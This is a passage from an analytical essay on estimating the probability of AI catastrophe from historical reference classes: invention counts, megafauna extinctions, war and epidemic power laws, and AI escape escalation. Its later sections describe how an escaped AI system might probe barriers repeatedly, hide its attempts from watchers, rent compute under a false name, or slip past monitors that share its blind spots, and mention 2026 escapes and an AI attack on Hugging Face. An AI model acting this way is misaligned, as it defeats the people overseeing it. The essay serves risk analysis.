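Refusing to use any estimate also creates a practical problem. A government that leaves AI unregulated because it can't calculate the risk is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom should have to justify it. That principle assigns the burden of proof, but the risk could still be large.

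### Four tests for a reference class

These disputes suggest some ways to compare reference classes without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The most important is to check whether the past cases and AI share a causal mechanism. Reactor accidents are informative about AI to the extent that both involve several safeguards failing for a common reason, but they are uninformative about a system that looks for ways around its safeguards.

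It also matters whether someone chose the cases before knowing how they turned out. This is true of the catalogue of weed-control insects but not of a list of famous computer worms, which are famous because of what they did.

Another test is whether anyone can count the times when nothing went wrong, which is possible for reactors but mostly not for laboratories.

The last test is to remove or reclassify one case and see how much the estimate changes. Hanson's growth record contains only three jumps. Without the latest one, the projected doubling time would be 3 to 5 weeks instead of 3 to 14, so the forecast would look more precise despite resting on less evidence. In a class with no catastrophes, reclassifying a single past case as a catastrophe would triple the estimated probability under the Jeffreys prior, however many cases there were.

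| Class | Shared mechanism | Membership fixed in advance | Countable non-events | Effect of one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new technologies | Weak | No; lists favour famous inventions | No | Small for common outcomes |
| Hazardous technologies | Partial: safeguards fail | Rarely | Yes for reactors, poorly for laboratories | One catastrophe would triple the estimate |
| Self-copying things | Partial: they spread but do not plan | Yes for weed-control insects, no for worms | Yes for weed-control insects, no for worms | Small for species, large for worms |
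| More capable species | Disputed | No | Poorly | Very large: most cases involve humans |
| Predictions of doom | None | No | Failures only | One success would end the 0% record |
| AI's own record | Strong for present systems | Partly | Only in company logs | Large: one test supplier links all four Claude incidents |

No class does well on all four tests. The species comparison is especially fragile, because humans caused almost all the extinctions in Freitas-Groff's data. Without those, the main cases left are introduced mammals that wiped out native birds on islands. AI's own record has the most relevant mechanism, but it covers only a short period and contains no catastrophe.

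A forecaster can use a different class for each stage from escape to catastrophe. AI's own record is the best source for the escape rate, and introduced species and laboratory infections offer some guidance on how often an escape spreads too far to be contained. For the final stage, in which a failure to regain control kills a large part of humanity, the main candidates are the species comparison and the hazardous technologies that have never caused such a disaster. The choice between these two affects the final probability most, and the tests help least with it.

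## What probabilities have been derived for AI from past cases?

Two studies from 2023 derived probabilities for AI from past cases. Freitas-Groff averaged base rates from several reference classes to estimate how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction. Steinhardt (2023), in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, counted the events that have killed a large share of the world's population and judged how much risk AI would add. Both studies are early and informal. Freitas-Groff calls the work a "rough, non-academic exercise", though it won a second prize of $37,500 in a contest run by Open Philanthropy.

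### Freitas-Groff's averages

Freitas-Groff uses five reference classes to estimate the chance of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. The figures below cover fifty years.

| Reference class | What it measures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, biological attacks and so on | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
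| More capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0.5% | 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given none so far | 3.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| AI incidents | Chance that AI kills eight billion people | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% | 58.5% |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.8% | 0.03% | |

The study's highest entry for AI incidents is 0.1% over ten years, or 0.5% over fifty years at the same yearly rate.

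Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, then to the known threats, and much less to the other three. The known threats probably give too low an estimate, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident and an AI system might do it on purpose. The product class is the vaguest, because nobody knows which kind of defect corresponds to a catastrophe. Its entries range from the 58.5% of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years to the roughly 2 in 10 billion chance of dying from contaminated meat.

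The overall averages of 4% and 0.03% are the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the same entries. A geometric mean multiplies the entries together and takes a root, so a single tiny entry can lower it greatly. For two equally weighted entries of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. The list of known threats includes the collapse of the vacuum of space, at 1 in 10<sup>660</sup> a year. An entry of zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest value.

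The arithmetic mean seems the better choice. If each weight expresses how likely a class is to be the right guide to AI, the rules of probability require adding the weighted entries. A geometric mean makes more sense for combining several forecasters' estimates of one quantity. The choice of mean affects the result much more than the weights do. Switching from one mean to the other changes the published result by a factor of more than 100, while weighting the five classes equally would give an arithmetic mean of about 2.6% and a geometric mean of about 0.09%, not far from the published averages.

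The calculations mostly cover the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so they give a probability of extinction by 2070 only if such AI arrived in about 2020. For someone who thinks it may arrive much later or never, that probability should be lower.

### Counting threatening inventions

Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of historic inventions for those that an observer could have feared would cause something like extinction, and found ten fairly distinct categories. With no extinctions in ten cases, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/(10 + 1), or 4.5%. Counting about ninety inventions individually gives 0.5%. A third method, which assumes that past technologies would have seemed threatening as often as today's emerging ones do, gives 5.9%. These are the ten-year figures. The fifty-year figures are slightly higher because they rest on fewer inventions, presumably those that are at least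 fifty years old.

The same history can give different estimates, depending on how technologies are grouped. Someone who counts gunpowder, dynamite and nuclear bombs as a single technology, explosives, has fewer harmless cases than someone who counts them separately, and so gets a higher estimate.

| Past cases, none fatal | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 2.4% |
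| 90 | 0.5% |

Much of this disagreement comes from the mistake of counting past inventions one by one and then treating all of AI as a single further invention. The ninety past inventions fall into ten categories, an average of nine per category. If AI also turns out to be nine inventions, the single-invention count gives a chance of about 4.6% that at least one of them causes extinction, almost the same as the chance from the category count.

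The estimate still depends mostly on the prior. Before any inventions are counted, the Jeffreys prior gives the first threatening one a 50% chance of ending humanity. Freitas-Groff therefore regards 4.5% as something like an upper bound. *A toy model for technological existential risk* takes a similar approach but gets a higher figure. It treats each technology as a ball drawn from an urn, with a black ball meaning extinction, and applies Laplace's rule, which gives 8.3% for ten categories. With a sceptical prior, the estimate would start low and barely change.

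The record rules out very high fatality rates, if we set aside the problem that only survivors can count inventions. If more than 37% of threatening categories of technology were fatal, humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving ten of them.

### Is superhuman AI like a human or like a lemur?

The species class produces the highest estimates. Half of all megafauna species, the largest land animals, died out between about 38,000 and 2,000 BC, as humans spread around the world. If AI did to us what humans did to them, our chance of extinction would be 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers that humans may be an exception among intelligent animals, and divides the losses by the number of living species of great apes (eight) or primates (450). The same can be done with genera, which are groups of closely related species, using four for great apes and 72 for primates.

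| Loss | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

The 16.8% is about the same as the 1 in 6 at the top of the study's range.

Dividing by eight amounts to assuming a one in eight chance that superhuman AI would affect us as humans affected the megafauna, and a seven in eight chance that it would be as harmless to us as gorillas are to other species. Dividing by 450 instead lowers the chance of the megafauna outcome to about 0.2%.

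Some reduction is reasonable. Humans come to mind as an example because of the damage they did, so using them alone means choosing a case by its outcome. Other apes are also clever and use tools, but none is known to have wiped out another species.

But the division by 450 is hard to defend. Superhuman AI would by definition exceed human abilities, so it should share whatever abilities set humans apart from lemurs. The number of primate species also depends on how zoologists classify them. If they split one lemur species into two, the estimated danger from AI would fall slightly, even though the animals' behavior had not changed. Dividing by eight has the same flaw, and the result is plausible only to someone who already thinks the chance is about one in eight.

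The undivided 50% also has problems. Steinhardt, following a 2006 review by the palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, concludes that humans were the main cause of these extinctions in many regions, but that a changing climate contributed and was probably the main cause in Eurasia. The losses were also concentrated among large animals that breed slowly. Humans are large and breed slowly too, but there are eight billion of us, spread over every continent. Steinhardt puts the loss at 34% of all mammals, compared with about 4% expected from the background rate. But Freitas-Groff gives almost the same figure for large and medium-sized mammals only, and both cite Wikipedia, so Steinhardt's figure probably leaves out small mammals.

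The extinctions also took thousands of years, and Freitas-Groff considers two ways of converting that time into a period for AI. If AI takes as much calendar time as a biological species, the human record implies almost no extinctions within fifty years. If the amount of computation matters instead, AI systems could perform as much in fifty years as all the humans who lived before the megafauna died out, and the whole loss would fall within that period. The published average of 6.7% is a compromise between these assumptions.

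Megafauna fared much worse where humans arrived suddenly. The Americas and Australia lost 62% to 80% of their megafauna species, while Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer, lost 11% to 26%. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the worry that AI could improve too quickly for people to adapt. Introduced mammals did much less harm than humans did. Each new predator raised a given island bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and new plant-eaters did not raise it at all.

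### What happened to the other human species?

A reader of the study suggested that other human species, such as the Neanderthals, were a closer comparison than mammoths. They competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same food and territory, and AI might compete with us for resources in a similar way. Freitas-Groff replied that the base rate was very unclear. Of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*, or about 6%. Some populations interbred with ours, which is not extinction in the relevant sense, and according to the paper Freitas-Groff found most convincing, climate change caused most of the other losses. The reader pointed out that some scholars had once blamed climate for the loss of the megafauna too. Freitas-Groff left the comparison out of the calculation but gave the species class more weight because of it.

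An argument on the website of the commentator Richard Hanania uses much the same history to get a base rate of about 100%. According to the argument, a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and the earlier species always disappeared. The argument is meant to show how easily people can produce whatever base rate they like, and it is presented alongside another that gets about 0% from a hundred major inventions.

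Neither 6% nor 100% is a good estimate. The 100% figure comes from counting species that evolved into their successors as if the successors had killed them. The 6% figure includes species that vanished before *Homo sapiens* existed and so never encountered it. Only a handful of other human species were left when *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa. All of them are now extinct, but researchers would need to know why each one disappeared to calculate a rate.

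### Curves fitted to deaths from AI

Freitas-Groff took a more direct approach, fitting a curve to the number of deaths in past incidents from the AI Incident Database and using it to estimate the chance of an incident that kills eight billion people. At most a few dozen of the past incidents had killed anyone, and more plausibly fewer than ten had. The yearly results were as follows.

| Harm included | Normal or lognormal curve | Pareto curve |
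|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused directly | Effectively zero | 1 in 43,000 |
| Direct and indirect deaths | Effectively zero | 1 in 22,000 |
| Deaths, plus people repressed with the help of AI | Effectively zero | 1 in 9,600 |

The answer depends on the shape of the curve. Normal and lognormal curves fall so fast that eight billion deaths are practically impossible, but a Pareto curve has a heavy tail. If every fatal incident kills at least one person, the chance that it kills at least $x$ people is $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly large incidents become rare. With $\alpha = 1$, one fatal incident in eight billion would kill everyone, and with $\alpha = 0.5$, one in 89,000 would. Ten incidents are too few to determine which value is right.

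None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. They also put the chance that AI kills everyone in a single year above the chance that any AI company founded since 1982 ever causes this, which Freitas-Groff attributes to a fluke of the fitting. These numbers should carry no weight. Even a curve that fitted well would describe only the kinds of accident in the data, such as car crashes. A curve fitted to deaths from meteorites over the past 200 years would make a billion deaths look impossible, although a large enough asteroid could cause them.

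If each AI system adds its own independent risk, the total grows with the number of systems. The exercise's estimates are then 10 to 100 times higher than if the risk depends only on whether anyone builds superhuman AI at all.

Newer data would not solve the method's problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed incidents with driverless and partly automated cars and found that 96% were rated negligible or minor in severity. Even two well-known fatal crashes, involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, were not rated severe. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a larger set of about 1,500 incidents from a tracker at MIT, rated for ten kinds of harm. But these ratings only rank the harms. A harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so nobody can extend a curve from them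 to a number of deaths. The escapes of 2026 don't help either, because none is known to have killed anyone and the Pareto curves leave out incidents without deaths.

### How much would AI control?

Freitas-Groff also estimated that superhuman AI would control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to humans, with averages of 16% to 26%, far above the figures for extinction. The comparisons include the half of the world's land that humans use, the 44% of the American economy that passes through government, and the 69% of work activities that machines could take over within fifty years if past trends continued.

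Most of these figures are shares, not probabilities, and "control" includes cases in which AI does exactly what people want, such as a factory run by obedient robots. The figures therefore don't measure the chance of an AI takeover in the usual sense. Freitas-Groff notes that takeover in this broader sense could increase humanity's potential. There is also an error somewhere in the averages, because the one for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is lower than the lowest estimate in its own range, 34.3%. A reasonable but loose conclusion is that past cases make it much easier to imagine AI running a large part of the economy than killing everyone.

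### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, started from death tolls instead of the technology, and used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour to find 85 events that had each killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, or about one every 50 years.

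Among the events that killed at least 1%, those ten times as deadly were roughly ten times as rare.

| Share of humanity killed | Events per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% | 0.08 | Count |
| At least 1% | 0.02 | Count |
| At least 10% | 0.002 | Fitted curve |

At a rate of 0.002 a year, the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years is about 5%. This is the most useful figure in either study for judging catastrophes as defined here, because it matches the death toll in that definition and is based on past events.

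The estimate is still quite uncertain. Even if the curve is exactly right, there have been only 11 events since 1500, so chance alone would allow anything from about 3% to 9%. If frequency fell somewhat faster, in inverse proportion to severity to the power of 1.5, the estimate would be 1.6%. The curve fails at the lower end, where it predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but only 0.08 a year were counted. Steinhardt suggests that smaller events may be missing from the lists or that the true curve may be lognormal, in which case the largest events would be rarer than the estimate implies. The curve must also fail at the upper end, since it implies that half of all events large enough to kill everyone would kill at least twice as many people as exist.

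The rate may also have changed. Steinhardt could not detect any trend between 1500 and 1900, and suspects that the apparent increase in the following decades comes from better records. Famines and major wars then became much rarer after about 1960. No event since the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 has killed 1% of humanity, but at the old rate a gap that long would occur about 27% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the world has become safer. Calendar time may also be the wrong measure of exposure. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the 1,900 years before, so if catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, there should now be many more of them per decade. Steinhardt doubts that they do, and the rarity of famines and major wars since about 1960 supports that view.

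Steinhardt then expects AI to add ten percentage points to the 5%. This figure is a personal judgement, which Steinhardt promised to defend separately, and does not come from the historical data. It would make AI twice as dangerous over 25 years as all the wars, famines and epidemics in the record combined.

### Has technology ever caused a catastrophe by itself?

Steinhardt observes that people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe, even by the 1% standard, which points towards a lower figure. Steinhardt left technological disasters out of the dataset because their death tolls were so small.

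The claim is right about accidents, which are the relevant events for a base rate of losing control. It is less informative about technology in general, because the lists sort events by their immediate cause. The Second World War is listed as a war, although its death toll depended on industrial weapons, and the smallpox deaths in the Americas are listed under disease, although European ships brought the virus there. Steinhardt stresses that most of the catastrophes had several causes. If an AI system helped to start a nuclear war, such a list would probably count the event as a war too, and not as a technological catastrophe.

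Steinhardt expects a higher risk from AI because it shares features with things that have caused catastrophes. To do global harm, something must either start out very large, like a volcanic eruption or climate change, or be able to grow. Pathogens and invasive species grow by copying themselves, and armies and empires grow because people coordinate. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, and humans have had no time to evolve defences against them. Steinhardt also thinks AI could be trained to cooperate in groups of any size, whereas humans evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150. Very few earlier technologies had even one of these features.

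This is a good reason to treat AI as more dangerous than an average invention, but it does not show how much more dangerous, because Steinhardt found the features by looking at catastrophes. To turn the features into a rate, someone would also have to count the many new self-copying things that did little harm, including most introduced species and most computer worms.

The study's account of extinction suggests a further limit. Most predators and pathogens do not wipe out their victims, because predators starve when prey becomes scarce and a pathogen that kills all its hosts dies with them. Steinhardt concludes that a species usually causes extinctions only if it meets victims that are not adapted to it and can survive without them. Humans met both conditions, the second because they ate many kinds of animals and plants. AI systems meet the first but not yet the second, because they run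 on chips that people make and in data centres that people supply with power. This dependence makes extinction less likely for now, but it would not prevent a smaller catastrophe, and it will weaken if robots take over that work.

Events since 2023 have strengthened the part of the argument about coordination among AI systems more than the part about self-copying. AI systems coordinated in the joint attack on Hugging Face, but early in 2026 METR doubted that agents could keep a rogue copy running.

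### Later estimates

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved away from calculating AI's risk from reference classes. In January 2026, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collected historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence, including the British colonisation of Australia, where a society with better technology displaced people who had lived there for tens of thousands of years. Such cases can show how a less powerful group loses control, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because they were chosen to illustrate the danger and nobody has counted the encounters between unequal societies that ended less badly.

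The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a different approach, a public dashboard on which several leading language models estimate the chance of various disasters. The questions range from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population, as Harford explains in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years, and the results may help them judge the forecasts of larger ones.

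| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff | AI causes human extinction | To 2070 | 0.03% or 4%, depending on the average |
| Steinhardt | Any cause except AI kills 10% of humanity | 25 years from 2023 | 5% |
| Steinhardt | AI's addition to that risk | 25 years from 2023 | 10 percentage points |
| Language models, in Harford | AI kills 10% of humanity | To 2050 | Below 5% |
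| Language models, in Harford | Any cause produces a catastrophe | To 2050 | 8.5% |
| Experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe | To 2050 | 2% |

The language models' and Steinhardt's estimates of the risk from causes other than AI are roughly similar. If AI accounts for less than 5 of the models' 8.5 points, other causes account for at least about 3.5, compared with Steinhardt's 5. Steinhardt's estimate for AI, however, is more than twice the models' and five times the experts'. One would expect this pattern if the historical record constrains estimates of the risk from other causes but not from AI.

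The newer forecasts are not independent checks on the older studies. Language models learn from text that probably includes both studies and many other published guesses, so they may be repeating a consensus. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best models are approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters, but that accuracy was measured on questions whose answers are now known. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that estimates of extinction risk had become no more rigorous since 2024 and lacked a validated method. Narayanan nevertheless advises the institute's panel of AI experts. The criticism applies less to the dashboard's questions about a thousand deaths, because their answers will eventually show whether the models forecast harm from AI well.

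## How does a rate of escapes become a probability of catastrophe?

In the formula $C = N \times r \times p$, the first two factors give the expected number of escapes, and $p$ is the chance that an escape grows into a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI developers have a combined five escapes a year for ten years, or 50 in total. If $p$ is the same for every escape and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is $1 - (1 - p)^{50}$. The middle column below shows this chance, and the outer columns show it for half and twice the escape rate.

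| Escalation probability | 25 escapes | 50 escapes | 100 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0025% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

Doubling the escape rate at most doubles the risk, while moving from the bottom row of the table to the top multiplies it by nearly 8,000. The escape rate, for which the historical data are best, therefore affects the risk estimate less than the escalation probability does. The escape rate still matters for policy, because halving the number of escapes roughly halves the risk in most of the table.

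Someone unsure which of the three rows is right might give each a one in three chance. The ten-year risk would then be about 13%, nearly all of it from the top row. So the practical disagreement is about how much weight to give high values of $p$, and a good safety record does little to settle it. If all 50 escapes were harmless, the weight on 1 in 100 would fall only from 33% to 23%. By the rule of three, lowering the upper bound on $p$ to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 harmless escapes.

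*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. One common method treats an unprecedented event as the end of a chain whose earlier steps have precedents, and multiplies the probabilities along the chain. Martin Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, for example, uses a chain of four steps. Beard and colleagues warn that a clear method is not necessarily objective. Their main example is a dispute in which Fouchier and his critics both used this method.

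Splitting $p$ into stages helps people find out where they disagree. An escalation probability of 1 in 100 could be the product of a 1 in 5 chance of spread beyond recall, a 1 in 4 chance of then failing to regain control, and a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophic harm after that. But if each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

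### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Another way to estimate escalation is to fit a curve to the sizes of past events and extend it beyond the largest one. Researchers often use a power law, another name for the Pareto curve that Freitas-Groff fitted to deaths from AI. Each tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same factor, $10^{\alpha}$, so large events are relatively more common when $\alpha$ is lower. In Steinhardt's count of catastrophes, $\alpha$ was about 1.

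Few everyday quantities follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines a United States in which heights do, but keep their real average of 1.7 metres. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Someone who measured a few hundred people would probably get the average badly wrong.

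Extending the curve assumes that the same process produces small and large events and that nothing else affects the largest ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts AI with asteroid impacts, which fit these assumptions well. Large and small asteroids obey the same physics, and a small one can't grow into a large one after it hits. Wars and epidemics fit less well because they grow after they start and people react to them.

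Even so, wars fit a power law well. Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 that caused at least 7,061 battle deaths are consistent with an $\alpha$ of about 0.53, so a war ten times as deadly is about 3.4 times as rare. The model gives a 43% chance per century of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War, which caused about 16.6 million battle deaths.

Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports Clauset's extrapolation to a war with a billion battle deaths, which is more than a tenth of humanity even before counting civilians. The median estimated wait for such a war was 1,339 years, with a range from under 400 to 11,000. Nautilus presents the lower end as a 5% chance of such a war within 400 years, but a constant rate with that median would give 19%, so the range probably describes uncertainty about the rate. If so, the chance of such a war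 in the next 25 years is about 1.3%, with a range of 0.2% to 4%.

A long calm does little to narrow such a range. Only five wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, compared with 19 between 1823 and 1939. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% contained a period at least that peaceful. The calm would have to last about a century beyond 2003 to show that the risk had fallen.

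The evidence on epidemics is more contested. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The distribution of death tolls had such a heavy tail that its average appeared to be infinite. When they capped deaths at the world's population, the average for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. A simple average of past epidemics probably understates the danger, because the record is too short to include the rarest and largest ones.

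*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) replied that a log-normal curve, whose tail eventually falls faster than a power law's, could explain the same data equally well. Artificial epidemics that Corral generated from a log-normal curve showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. The power law fit the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths well enough, but the log-normal fit significantly better when Corral included smaller epidemics.

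The estimated chance that an epidemic kills 800 million people, however, depends less on the shape of the fitted curve than on the death toll at which the curve starts. Cirillo and Taleb's curve, fitted to epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, implies that about one in 220 epidemics of the kind they listed would be that large. Corral's log-normal curve implies about one in 330. A power law that Corral fitted from about 33,000 deaths upwards implies about one in 50.

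Researchers who extrapolate to extreme solar storms have the same difficulty. Beard and colleagues quote one who concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Unlike AI escapes, all these hazards have a record of large events to extrapolate from.

### What makes a small event grow

A fitted curve shows how often events become large, but not why. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars reach their final size. Large wars became large because the fighting intensified. They were not unusually long, and they did not typically begin with intense fighting. In each further year of war, there was about a 10% risk that the yearly death toll would double, and about a 1% risk that it would rise at least tenfold. Overall, decreases were about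 as likely as increases of the same size.

Large civil wars were an exception, tending to become less intense once they passed about 500 deaths a year. Clauset and colleagues suggest that rebels have limited capacity to expand a war, whereas states can raise taxes, conscript soldiers and bring in allies. They assumed that wars between states do not slow down as they grow, and their simulations produced realistic sizes for these wars only when fighting could intensify. This result is less secure than the one for civil wars because they had yearly figures for only 18 interstate wars that lasted more than a year, so they borrowed the growth rates from civil wars and multiplied the starting sizes by 20.

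Even with escalation slowed in the largest conflicts, the forecasts were very uncertain. For a hypothetical civil war in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, most of the simulated death tolls fell between 1,000 and a million. The probability that an AI escape escalates similarly depends on whether something slows it as it grows, and past technologies are an imperfect guide to that.

### Why AI might escalate differently

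Stix and colleagues expect the threat to grow as AI systems become more capable and as companies and governments give them more access to important systems. They also warn that one failure could set off others in connected systems, but they don't estimate how likely any of this is. The numbers in the following examples are invented and show only how each difference could change $p$.

An AI system may look for ways around the measures taken against it, whereas a reactor cannot and a virus evolves without a plan. Suppose that five independent barriers each stop 90% of attempts to get past them. A single random failure would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past all five. A system that could make 1,000 attempts would have about a 1% chance of success, and more if it learned from its failures.

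But failed attempts give the operators a chance to notice and shut the system down. If each attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a shutdown, the chance of success falls to about 1 in 10,000. That estimate assumes operators detect attempts promptly, and in 2026 some developers took months to discover what their agents had done. A system that knew people were watching might also hide its attempts.

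Copying mainly affects the chance that something that escapes will spread beyond recall. Software can copy itself much faster than an animal can breed. However, the most capable AI models need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, while a worm can run on an ordinary computer and a pathogen can grow in any susceptible person. These needs limit where an escaped AI system could hide, and the owner of a data centre can disconnect a machine or cut its power. The limit on hiding places will weaken if smaller computers can run capable models or if an escaped system can pay for computing power under a false name.

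Identical copies of a model are also likely to fail in the same circumstances. If all 50 escapes in the worked example happened in one week, the ten-year escape rate would be unchanged, but responders would have to handle them all at once, so each would be more likely to escalate. But identical copies can be easier to fix, because a developer that corrects a fault can update every copy under its control, whereas each biological laboratory has to retrain its own staff.

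Defenders can also use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour and repair software, and they will usually have much more computing power than an escaped system. Their advantage would be smaller if the escaped model were more capable than the ones monitoring it, or if the monitors were copies of that model and missed the same warning signs.

The escalation probability may also change over time. If it started at 1 in 10,000 and doubled every year as systems became more capable, five escapes a year would lead to about a 40% chance of catastrophe over ten years, with half of the expected catastrophes in the final year. If it started at 1 in 100 and halved every year because people learned from small accidents, the chance would be about 10%.

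People can realistically hope to learn from small accidents. Reactor operators did, and the break-in at Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. But AI developers replace models much faster than operators replace reactors, so a lesson about one model may not apply to the next. People also can't learn from small accidents if the first escape that spreads is already a catastrophe.

Stix and colleagues argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat for ever. Even if developers solved misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend, ordinary malfunctions could still occur. The claim is plausible over an unlimited period, because even a constant 0.1% yearly chance of a threat gives a more than 50% chance of at least one within 700 years. But the argument doesn't show that the chance is high in any particular decade, and people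 may contain a threat before it does great harm.

Several restraints on an escaped system work only while defenders can detect and outmatch it, so evidence from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones.

### Would anyone be left to record a catastrophe?

Observation selection effects may distort records of the worst events, as they may distort the record of failed predictions of extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that these effects make people underestimate the risk of extinction.

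Their example is a giant volcanic eruption that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given period. Of the 500 planets that have one, 50 still have people afterwards, as do all 500 planets without one. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, therefore have an eruption in their past. People who took 9% as the true probability would be too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, the factor is

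$$\frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the event and $Q$ is the chance that people survive it. As $Q$ approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't support any confident estimate for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this conclusion is wrong because it leaves out the evidence that survival provides about the eruption rate. If eruptions were frequent, survivors would find misleadingly few of them in the record, but anyone surviving for long would also be very unlikely. According to Thomas, these two effects cancel out, so with a long enough record the observed rate is a good estimate of the true one.

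To see why, suppose geologists look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, an observed rate of 1 in 11. That history is about 5,000 times more likely if the true rate is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2. The deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect this comparison, because people had to survive exactly two of them in either case. Survivors can use the factor of 5.5 to predict what they should find if they already know the true rate, but not to correct the rate they observe.

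Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian could treat the record like a series of coin tosses, and a human with the same facts about Earth should reach the same estimate. The argument relies on a disputed view of how to reason from one's own existence when the outcome affects how many people ever live. Still, anyone who rejects it must explain why the human and the Martian should disagree, so Thomas seems to have the better case. If so, the fact that humanity survived past threats is evidence that they were less deadly than people feared, even though only survivors can count those threats.

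*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of human survival to put an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If the yearly risk is $\mu$, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. It is probably also lower than 1 in 87,000, which would give a 10% chance of survival. The rule of three gives a similar ceiling of 1 in 67,000. If the count starts with the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the 10% bound falls to 1 in 870,000.

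They then tested whether a selection effect could have distorted these bounds. If a species needs a long time to produce scientists who can date its fossils, those scientists will always find a long history of survival. In the simplest model, this effect raised the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly scientists tended to appear. The effect was small because, if extinction were frequent, the few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually quickly, and their scientists would find only a short history.

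The bounds become unreliable if scientists can appear only after a nearly fixed delay of about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible, and Thomas argues that even then the bounds would need no correction, because surviving the delay is evidence of low risk. On either view, the bounds suggest that natural extinction risk is probably below about 0.1% per century. They do not apply to AI, nuclear war or engineered pathogens, which early humans never faced.

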